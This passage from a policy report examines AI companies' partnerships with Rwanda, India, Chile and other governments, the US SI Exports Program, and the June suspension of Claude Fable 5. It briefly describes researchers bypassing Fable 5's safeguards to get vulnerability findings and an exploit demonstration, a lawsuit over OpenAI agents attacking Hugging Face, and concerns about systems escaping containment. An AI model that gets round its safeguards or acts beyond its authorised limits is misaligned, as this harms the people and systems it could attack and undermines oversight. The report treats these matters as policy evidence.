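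The government's practical reasons are stronger. OpenAI puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa at about 5.6 million, and training colleges can't train that many in a few years. Fortune (2026) reported that Bill Gates called AI a "game changer" for access to good care. A nurse working alone usually has no alternative to an imported tool, whatever Rwandan developers might build in ten years. Birhane's objection about local products therefore matters less in the clinics than in the ministry, where developers could use their training to build either services tied to Claude or services that work with any model. Her other objection, that imported systems may not fit, matters more in the clinics, because a patient with no doctor nearby can't easily get a second opinion.

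India's government gives different reasons for working with foreign developers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw described a strategy of democratisation, scale and sovereignty. The think tank Brookings found that many speakers at the summit took sovereignty to mean meeting specific national needs, such as public services in India's 22 official languages, rather than building every part of an AI system at home. On this view, India can use Claude for a court helpline and still call its AI sovereign, as long as it could replace Claude if necessary.

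### What size can buy

India probably has some bargaining power with American AI developers. At the summit, Sarvam AI introduced a model with 105 billion parameters that works in 22 Indian languages. The government plans to buy another 20,000 advanced chips, and Google, Microsoft and Indian conglomerates are spending heavily on data centres in the country. Sarvam's model may not match the best American ones, but an Indian ministry can at least threaten to use it. India's number of users also matters. A developer that handles Hindi badly will lose customers to one that handles it well, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had reason to improve their Hindi even without a summit.

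Developers can earn far less from 14 million Kinyarwanda speakers than from a hundred million speakers of another language, but translating a test, hiring clinicians to check it and retraining a model cost roughly as much. If companies set priorities by revenue, small languages will come last, even where the models advise nurses. A grant can correct this. The Gates Foundation could make Kinyarwanda safety tests a condition of its funding, but the published terms don't show that it has.

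India has used its position mainly to get investment, local data processing and attention to its languages. It doesn't appear to have asked for the access to unreleased models that Britain has, and would have had difficulty using that access. In late 2026 Anthropic was still looking forward to working with the India AI Safety Institute "once it becomes operational", according to Business Today's *Anthropic to set up applied AI lab in India by early 2027*. The same article reports that the technology ministry plans a consultation paper on AI regulation, so India may still turn some of the companies' promises into legal requirements. But it agreed with the United States in February on regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, which will make strict testing rules harder to introduce.

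India's size did not protect it from the American restrictions in June. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, it shut down its two most powerful models everywhere for almost three weeks. Lakshmi T put India's share of Anthropic's customers at 5.8 per cent in 2025, a large share for one country but not enough to make the company defy its home government.

Rwanda's bargaining power comes from being first. Anthropic and OpenAI both want an African success that they can show to larger countries, and Rwanda is small enough for a programme to reach much of the population quickly. A public complaint from Kigali about unsafe advice in clinics would embarrass OpenAI while it was trying to expand into Kenya and Nigeria. The threat is hard to use, though, because Rwanda may lose tools that its nurses still need.

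Rwanda would do better to bargain before the expansion, together with the three countries that are due to join. The four countries have more than 300 million people and could ask for the same things: a copy of the clinical data, safety tests in each local language before a tool reaches patients, and a year's notice before support ends. They could also borrow from India. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the Indian laboratory could show what might be possible in sub-Saharan Africa. Results in Hindi or Tamil will not show whether a tool works for patients who speak Kinyarwanda, but Rwandan researchers could use the Samiksha method, starting with the questions that nurses and patients ask in their own clinics.

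## Chile and the American export programme: what companies and Washington gain

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with OpenAI in California in November 2026. Under it, Chile pays OpenAI nothing and OpenAI promises no investment. Although the three-page text consists mostly of plans for courses and meetings, Sam Altman signed it himself for OpenAI, and the US Department of Commerce supports it. OpenAI can hope for later sales, and the American government wants other countries to build their public services on American technology.

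### From free courses to paid projects

The Chilean programme has two phases. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reported that the first is free and open to any public body, but agencies that want their own projects will have to pay in the second. The ministry did not say what these projects might cost. According to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), the joint committee can recommend projects but cannot approve contracts or commit money, so each sale would need a separate agreement on price, privacy and security.

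The memorandum does not oblige Chile to buy anything. But the committee will choose the first agencies and the first uses, and OpenAI's representatives on it will probably learn which tasks take officials longest. The memorandum also names two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex. Officials who train on them will save useful instructions, write small programs and help colleagues do the same. When the free phase ends, their agency can pay OpenAI or ask its officials to start again with another product. If it holds an open tender, the people who write the requirements could easily describe the product they already know.

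Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, made a similar objection. Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reported her complaint that a supplier would help identify the state's needs before any tender existed. As the government had stressed, the memorandum is not a purchase and gives OpenAI no exclusive rights, but OpenAI could still learn a lot from it, which was Yeomans's worry. Chile could remove much of OpenAI's advantage by publishing the committee's minutes and teaching the courses on at least two companies' chatbots. Lincolao had signed an agreement with ElevenLabs the week before, but that AI company is best known for artificial voices and is not an obvious substitute for OpenAI.

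OpenAI has already moved one government from a nominal price to usage-based charges. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for American federal agencies, and GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that they could have ChatGPT for $1 per agency. Under a follow-on deal that GSA expected to start on 1 October 2026 and run for 27 months, agencies pay according to how much they use. OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. More than a million government employees already had access when OpenAI announced the deal. The waived fee would come to $180 million a year for a million users, but agencies that got used to ChatGPT for $1 will now pay for their usage. FedScoop, a trade news site, reported that the deal contains no spending commitment, so agencies can cut back when they like. OpenAI has not announced a price for Chile.

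The courses on checking outputs, protecting sensitive information and keeping a human in charge could also give Chilean agencies shared working habits. If officials in ten agencies learn to compare every figure in a chatbot's draft with the original file, they will soon expect it of one another. That habit would carry over to a rival company's chatbot more easily than skill in giving tasks to Codex would, so a ministry that wanted the safety benefit without becoming dependent on one supplier would spend most of the course on checking.

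The ministry has also said that the necessary controls and evaluations will be identified before it introduces or extends any use of AI. This could be the strongest safety commitment in the agreement, but in the published accounts the ministry does not say who will identify the controls or whether anyone can stop a project that fails its evaluation.

### Objections in Chile

In response to worries about personal data, Lincolao said that a memorandum involves no exchange of data and that this happens only in a purchase or tender, according to La Nación's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI y descarta intercambio de datos*. The courses will use open and artificial data. Her answer covers the free phase but not the paid one, when an agency might want a chatbot to read real case files. Chile has postponed its new data protection law until December 2027, according to Infobae. The first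 paid projects could therefore begin before the law applies.

Claudia López, a researcher at Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), accepted that AI could improve public services but feared that preferential treatment could turn one company into a "privileged supplier" holding much of the population's data. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prize-winning computer scientist, questioned the choice of OpenAI. California's attorney general had just sued the company over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. A company accused of losing control of its agents may still be able to teach careful chatbot use, because the two require different skills. The lawsuit is a better reason to look closely at any later project in which an OpenAI agent would act on government systems.

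The memorandum also includes confidentiality terms, which El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) listed among the opposition's grievances. Jaime Araya, another deputy, asked Chile's Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government acts, whether the minister had the power to sign. Guzmán reported in *Contraloría oficia a Ximena Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI* that the Comptroller's office gave the ministry ten working days to respond to a request dated 18 November. The office does not appear to have published a conclusion by late November. If the confidentiality terms cover the committee's risk reviews, outsiders will be unable to judge whether the promised controls exist.

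### The American SI Exports Program

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the US Department of Commerce's American SI Exports Program supports the Chilean partnership, and that the company is an "anchor partner" of the programme. Neither OpenAI nor Chile has said what that support was. Lincolao had already mentioned talks with OpenAI in October, before Commerce chose its first export groups, so the programme may have had little to do with starting the talks.

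The programme began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump issued on 23 July 2025 to promote exports of the American AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the department launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A week later the International Trade Administration, the branch of Commerce that promotes exports, asked the public for comments (International Trade Administration, 2025). Companies could apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026. The programme was then called the American AI Exports Program, but by November Commerce had replaced "AI" in the name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

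International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions for a consortium, a group of companies that sells together:

- Its package must cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, although an individual customer may buy only some of these.
- The company that leads it, called the anchor member, must be American.
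- American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware.
- Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns the model. For an open model, it can be enough that an American company adapts, secures and supports it.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from, or belong to, a "country of concern", a group that includes China.

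The Commerce Department received 78 applications. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (The Free Press Journal) reports that on 16 November it named 33 consortia under 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats would offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Selected groups also get faster export licence reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, though Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. A software agreement like Chile's needs few or no chips, so OpenAI probably gains more there from the diplomats' introductions than from faster licensing.

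The programme's safety requirements concern cybersecurity and privacy. The anchor member must describe how it will protect the software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards the protections will meet. Officials consider this when deciding whether a package serves the American national interest. Such measures can keep intruders out of a ministry's chatbot, but they don't stop the chatbot from wrongly telling a pensioner that she isn't entitled to a payment.

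Commerce does not ask applicants to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents to the host government or teach officials to check outputs. Applicants may include training in their proposals but don't have to, so the Chilean courses on human oversight go beyond anything Washington required. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had recommended baseline security guardrails for packages that give foreign countries large amounts of advanced computing power. Commerce instead let companies describe their own measures and said it would judge each proposal as a whole. It could have asked for more without creating a new body, since it already oversees CAISI, the American institute that tests models before release.

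### What Washington gains

Commerce's call for proposals states two aims, extending American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, as saying that American leadership depends on the ability to export AI to allies. Commerce generally sees a stronger case for a package when a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and American officials can influence the choice. By that measure, Chile's agreement could be a success for Washington even if Chile never buys a data centre, because agencies that organise their work around ChatGPT will be harder for a Chinese supplier to win over.

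In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal that would allow the sale of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Washington can favour American companies through its chip controls as well as through promotion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published on 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can get without one. The government says it wants to keep computing power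 from China and other rivals, and an American parent company may well be easier to supervise. The rule still makes it simpler for these five countries to rent computing from American companies than to build their own.

The programme allows a foreign company to supply the main hardware or the model for its own country as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in exceptional cases and only if the American commerce secretary decides that this advances the American national interest. Chile leads Latam-GPT, a regional project to develop a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. A Chilean company that wanted to include such a model in an American package might have to persuade officials in Washington that its participation would benefit the United States.

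Some of the programme's supporters want the government to do less. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned the Commerce Department not to become a gatekeeper, because Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were already winning large foreign deals on their own. ITIF also advised the department to promote American AI on its economic and security benefits rather than on values. OpenAI did appeal to values, launching its country programme with talk of "democratic AI". ITIF's approach may spread safety practices more easily, since a government that objects to American lectures on values can still accept a course on spotting errors. But when a company advertises democratic values, critics can hold it to them.

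Stan also mentioned reports that the administration would name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as AI "national champions". If it does, a host government that fines one of these companies, or suspends its product after an incident, could end up in a dispute with the United States as well as with the company.

### What the companies gain

OpenAI's most obvious gain is customers. According to Lincolao, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. A government can add whole workforces as users at once, and its approval may reassure hesitant banks and hospitals. Anthropic's opening week in Tokyo served the same purpose.

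Companies also need electricity and land for data centres. The Chilean memorandum provides neither, but partnerships in other countries have been mainly about infrastructure, as with Stargate UAE and Anthropic's planned campus in Queensland. Constantin noted that OpenAI's George Osborne has also courted Canada for data centres.

Foreign governments and their funds can also supply capital. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was among Stargate's first investors and later bought its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI therefore deals with the same small circle of people in Abu Dhabi as customers, partners in a data centre and shareholders.

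A partnership can also keep competitors out. The export programme bars Chinese companies from its packages, but it cannot stop a Chilean agency from downloading a Chinese model or using Latam-GPT. According to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*, Chile's previous science minister welcomed Costa Rica's entry into that project as a step towards the region's technological autonomy. CENIA, where López works, is Chile's technical representative in the project, so it has an interest in the state keeping its options open. But her warning doesn't depend on that interest, and the Chilean memorandum leaves the ministry free to support Latam-GPT as well. In practice, an agency has to find people to run an open model, while OpenAI offers free courses for its own. Once an office is used to ChatGPT, it probably won't switch to an open model that is only as good.

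### Advocacy abroad

Companies that invest in a country, or might invest, also get its government to listen to their views on its laws. In its *EU Economic Blueprint*, published in April 2025, OpenAI urged the European Union to increase its computing capacity by at least 300 per cent by 2030, create a €1 billion fund for AI pilot projects, teach 100 million Europeans basic AI skills and simplify its rules. All of these measures might benefit Europeans, and they would also benefit OpenAI, which sells the kind of product that the pilots would test and the trained workers would use.

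The request for simpler rules is the hardest of these to judge in general terms. A company operating in 27 countries may have to give several authorities the same information in different forms, and ending that duplication would make nobody less safe. But politicians could also describe abolishing a duty to report serious incidents as simplification, and that would make people less safe. A legislator therefore has to ask which clause the company wants to remove.

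Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was blunter about copyright in Australia. In Sydney in October 2025, he said companies can build frontier models in countries with American-style "fair use" but will have difficulty doing so in countries that keep traditional copyright rules. He also said OpenAI would be in Australia either way, which weakened the pressure on the government because Australia stood to lose some model training but not the company. The government ruled out a copyright exemption later that month, and OpenAI still launched its Australian programme.

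Australian officials recorded that Anthropic linked its proposed investment to copyright more directly. Neither company was asking for anything improper, but lobbying is harder to resist when the ministry that wants the data centre also advises on the law.

### When profit and safety agree

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic says it exists to help the world make a safe transition to powerful AI. Many of their employees no doubt believe this. For an outsider, the best evidence that a company cares about safety is something it gave up for safety. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted access to Mythos, although a less principled company might have done the same for fear of lawsuits or of Washington. The Chilean courses don't show whether OpenAI is motivated by safety or revenue, because they cost it little and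 promote its product, so a company that cared only about either one would offer them.

The two motives often lead to the same practices. An official who pastes a patient's file into the wrong chatbot harms the patient and embarrasses both the ministry and the supplier. A ministry that sends out letters with invented legal references may cancel its subscription. Strong security keeps a model's weights from both criminals and competitors. Even human oversight has a commercial advantage, because the official who approved a bad answer will take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the company. Ministries should be careful about this last benefit, because an official who has to approve 300 chatbot decisions a day can't review them properly, and her signature mainly protects the supplier.

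Commercial interests conflict with safety when a safety practice makes the product slower or less used. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to write a reply to a citizen. A chatbot drafts it in two, and checking the draft properly takes another 12. The ministry saves six minutes with the check and 18 without it. Chile's committee will judge the programme partly by time saved, and on that measure an office that skips the check does three times as well as one that doesn't. OpenAI also has more to gain from an office that handles more letters, and it earns nothing when officials decide that a task is unsuitable for a chatbot. It could encourage offices to skip the check, without telling them to, by presenting the 18-minute saving as the success.

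Reporting incidents can create the same conflict, because an early warning protects the customer but may damage the company's reputation.

These gains don't determine whether a particular practice is useful. An insurance company inspects a factory's sprinklers to save itself money, and the sprinklers put out fires just as well. If Chilean officials catch more errors after OpenAI's course than before it, the course has made them more careful, regardless of what OpenAI hoped to sell. The committee could check this by counting how often officials correct a draft and how many errors still reach the public, and report both numbers alongside the time saved.

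The company's motive helps predict what a course will leave out and when the company might lose interest. Chile should probably ask someone other than OpenAI, perhaps CENIA, to write the lesson on when not to use the chatbot. The ministry should also own the teaching materials, so its instructors can keep using them if OpenAI shortens the course once the paid phase begins.

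## Commercial reach and local control compared

At the launch of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he wanted much of the world to build on "democratic AI". CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide* reported the remark and added that it was not yet clear how much control the company would cede. Critics argue that such programmes extend the companies' reach more than the host countries' control. Eighteen months after the launch, there are enough agreements to test that claim.

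### Five powers

A government controls an AI system to the extent that it can enforce its agreement with the supplier, inspect the model, change the model's behaviour, keep using it when the company or the US government objects, and switch to another supplier. The table is based on published terms and events up to late November 2026. Several contracts are secret and may give the host government more control than the table shows.

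| Host and company | Enforce the agreement | Inspect the model | Change its behaviour | Keep access over objections | Switch supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, OpenAI | Probably, for commercial contracts | Only with OpenAI's approval | By asking OpenAI, or by instructions in its own applications | No | Yes, to its own or open models |
| Estonia, OpenAI | The foundation probably can | From outside, by testing answers | Yes for the pupils' app, no for the model beneath it | No | Yes, teachers already have Gemini |
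| Malta, OpenAI | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes, the course works with any chatbot |
| Britain, three developers | No | Yes, in depth, if the developer agrees | By reporting faults that the developer may repair | No | Yes, though the GOV.UK assistant uses Claude |
| Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably not | Not under the agreements | No | No | Yes |
| Australia, Anthropic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
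| Australia, OpenAI | No, the government is not a party | No | No | No | Yes |
| India, OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly voluntary pledges | No | Only through its weight as a market | No | Yes, for some tasks to Sarvam's model |
| Rwanda, Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably not | Not in the published terms | Not in the published terms | No | Harder for clinics than for offices |
| Chile, OpenAI | No | No | No | No | Yes, but staff will have learned OpenAI's tools |

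No host government can force a company or the US government to keep a model running. Only Britain inspects models in depth, and it does so by invitation. Estonia had psychologists write the criteria for an app, which gave its pupils a different product but did not change the underlying model.

Host governments have the most control over switching suppliers, partly because their agreements are weak. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic binds neither party, so Australia could sign with a competitor at any time. A government that wants a firmer commitment from a supplier will usually have to make one in return, such as a minimum spend or a longer term, which makes it harder to leave.

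The critics are therefore right that the partnerships have expanded the companies' reach more than the hosts' control. OpenAI and Anthropic gained users, sites for data centres and introductions to ministries, while most hosts gained cheap access and some training. But the programmes have seldom taken control away from a host, because few of these governments had any of the five powers over ChatGPT before they signed, even though their citizens were already using it. The programmes could still erode control slowly, if an agency builds so much of its work around one product that it can't in practice use its right to leave.

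### Data, hardware, models and law

Governments often treat a data centre on their own soil as the main part of sovereign AI. A ministry might store its files in a domestic data centre, on chips that a local company owns, and use an American model to process them. This arrangement involves four kinds of control, and having the data centre in the country secures only some of them.

The ministry controls its data fairly well. It can forbid moving the files abroad and hold the encryption keys itself. But if an American company runs the storage, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant demand any data the company controls, wherever the data is stored. Using a local operator therefore protects the data better than just storing it in the country.

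If the developer leaves a partnership, the hardware stays, as happened in Norway. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre at Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips due by the end of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the infrastructure company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were expected to own the site equally, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. OpenAI still counted Norway among its partner countries in January 2026, but it never concluded the deal. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported that Microsoft would rent 30,000 chips there instead, on top of an earlier commitment worth $6.2 billion. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* said the new rental would start in 2027.

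Local ownership let the owners at Narvik find another tenant, but it gave the Norwegian government no say over who rented the chips or which models would run on them.

Control over the model depends on who holds its weights and who may alter them. In the example of the imagined ministry, the developer has both powers. If the developer withdraws, the ministry still has a data center, and its engineers could run an open model there if they know how and the data center's owner allows it.

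Legal control can override the other three. The host country's courts can give orders to the local operator, and Washington can give orders to the developer. If these orders conflict, a developer with its headquarters, staff and investors in the United States will almost certainly obey Washington. This was largely a theoretical worry until June 2026.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

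Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

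The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get from other models.

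Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute. Officials also had a reason to hurry. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses better than almost any human expert. If the bypass had unlocked those abilities, foreign intelligence services could have used them within hours. But the government could have asked for tests before it cut off foreign users of a product that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

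The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Programmers in Nairobi or Santiago got a slightly more cautious Fable because of negotiations between Anthropic and a foreign government.

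Anthropic also made promises to the US government that no host government in the table has obtained. When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give American evaluators expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will work beside them. The company will also notify officials of serious bypasses and set aside computing power for government research. These promises are voluntary too, but Anthropic made them just after the US government had shown that it could stop the product.

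### How foreign users fared

The order targeted foreigners, but for the first two weeks Americans also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that these organisations' foreign employees could use it without an export licence, while other companies remained subject to the licensing restrictions. A Brazilian engineer could therefore use the model at an approved American bank but not at Brazil's central bank.

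Fable 5 became available again to everyone at once, but foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September.

In April, by contrast, only the United States and British governments had access to an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to offer the model to British banks. Germany's cybersecurity agency was limited to conversations about how the model worked, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

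In early June Anthropic opened the preview to organisations in 15 more countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed its government's inclusion, and cited the Financial Times' list of other countries: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and ENISA were also due to get access. Anthropic did not publish the list, and organisations in a country may have access without its government having it. Rwanda, which has a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, is not among the reported countries, though three of the 15 remain unidentified. Having a partnership with Anthropic seems largely separate from having access to its strongest model.

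The American firms Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the preview after the June order, while Anthropic withdrew its invitation to ENISA. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* argued that the order left Anthropic to decide case by case who kept the model, and that the company had not explained its criteria. Neither the Australian nor the Japanese government appears to have said whether it kept the preview during those weeks.

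Washington has also used softer means. When it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the company shared details of its vetted partners with the authorities. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," Sam Altman wrote. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a US block on early access for Britain's AI Security Institute. If so, the block cannot have covered everything, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September.

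Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, worked throughout June, so most public services mainly needed software that could fall back on an older model. National Law Review advised companies to check which model names their systems called and what happened when one stopped responding. A tutoring app or a court helpline could have carried on with Opus 4.8, perhaps less well. A cyber-defence agency would be worse off without the newest model, because its attackers might have it.

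Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce, with a continuing risk that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it saw fit. No published partnership agreement requires a company to resist such an order, or even to warn the host in advance. Microsoft has gone further by promising to go to court over any order to suspend its European cloud services, though a court case may take longer than 18 days.

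### The argument over sovereign AI

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, made perhaps the sharpest case that decisive power stays abroad, after news that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It may therefore see foreign institutes' reliance on early access to American models as an attempt by outsiders to govern American technology. McBride called any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious".

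His argument is stronger than the usual complaint about dependence because it concerns the host with the most to offer. Britain has specialists, classified knowledge and a close alliance with the United States. If Britain cannot count on seeing a model, Chile and Malta certainly can't. The argument also doesn't assume bad faith, since Anthropic may want British testers to have every model and still be unable to send one.

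Sovereignty matters most when the host, the company and Washington want different things. An agreement without legal force works about as well as a treaty while their interests align, but when they disagree, judging by the table, the host's only power is usually to leave.

McBride's forecast may be too gloomy. The Next Web pointed out that a single withheld model could be an exception, and the institute was testing new models again by October.

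Defenders of partnerships argue that few governments could pay by themselves for anything like the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, and that a country waiting for a domestic model forgoes years of benefits. A nurse in Rwanda who needs a second opinion this year, for example, gains little from a national model in 2035. George Osborne makes this case for OpenAI when he urges governments to get more use out of AI tools. He has a commercial interest in selling those tools, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

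The stronger part of the defence is that partnerships can give host governments influence over AI companies' products. British testers found faults in OpenAI's safeguards, and the company repaired them for users everywhere. If Britain had spent the same money on a national chatbot, it would have controlled a product that few people used and had no effect on the ones they did use. Anthony Albanese made a similar point when he told the United Nations in September that countries should "shape AI development rather than be passively shaped by it", as The Straits Times reported. Other host countries can't simply copy Britain, because this kind of influence takes expertise, and an institute that is small or not yet operating will have few faults to report.

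Which side is right depends a good deal on the task, and a government can accept foreign models for some tasks while refusing them for others. The defenders have the better case for lessons, translation and drafting letters, because an interruption would be a nuisance and several suppliers could do the work. McBride's warning should weigh more for cyber defence, the power grid and any other service that must keep running during a dispute with the United States.

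### Binding law, joint purchasing and open models

Law can provide much of the control that the partnerships lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model through an API or the source code, either directly or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

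Estonia and Malta therefore have more power than the table shows, although they exercise it through the EU. An Estonian official who distrusts the model behind the pupils' app cannot order an evaluation, but she can try to persuade the Commission to start one, whereas a Chilean official has no comparable body to ask.

Australia may get something similar from its planned law. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, complained in September that "we have no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted the government to tell companies that they must follow Australian rules if they operate in Australia. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said Britain's institute "has no teeth" because it depends on volunteers, and called for mandatory testing.

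The AI Act lets the Commission keep a model out of the European market, but it gives the Commission no means of making Anthropic supply one to ENISA, or of making Washington allow it. Recalling a model, the Commission's strongest power, would also hurt Europe, because every school and hospital there that relies on the model would lose it. The threat of a recall is more believable when they have an alternative.

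Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the Act sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But in October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing dangerous systems and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first. A European law can require reports about models sold in Europe, but it has much less power over a system that escapes from an experiment in California to a computer in Sydney.

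Joint purchasing gives a government more bargaining power without a new law. The American government buys ChatGPT for all its federal agencies together, at a large discount. Estonia's foundation does the same on a small scale, negotiating for nearly every upper secondary school. Besides a discount, several countries buying together could ask for a year's notice before a service ends, an older model as a fallback, their data in a form that a competitor can read, and safety tests in each of their languages. A joint contract would make these promises enforceable, and a company would be more reluctant to disappoint several customers at once.

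Even a well-drafted contract covering ten ministries might not preserve their access to a model if the US government ordered the supplier to cut them off, because suppliers' contracts usually excuse them when a government order prevents delivery. The ministries could at least require the supplier to tell them of an order immediately and help them move to another model.

Open models are the best answer to a shutdown, because nobody can recall a copy that a ministry has on its own machines. The ministry can also test it as often as it likes and train it further without permission. Anthropic's tests in June support this option, since one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the disputed tasks was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for releasing models that anyone can download. For that kind of work, an agency with an open model would have lost little during the suspension.

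A ministry running an open model itself would have to find engineers, pay for chips and write its own safeguards, and no company would be there to notice misuse. It may distrust a Chinese model for some purposes. Domestic models, such as Sarvam's in India, or the regional Latam-GPT avoid this problem but may be weaker. Open models also leave the ministry dependent on the United States, which can refuse to license the chips they run on. Even so, a modest open model on existing computers makes a good reserve. The ministry could test this reserve by disconnecting the main supplier for a day and seeing which services stop.

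### The September call

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for control of frontier models. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission.

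The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
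3. Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

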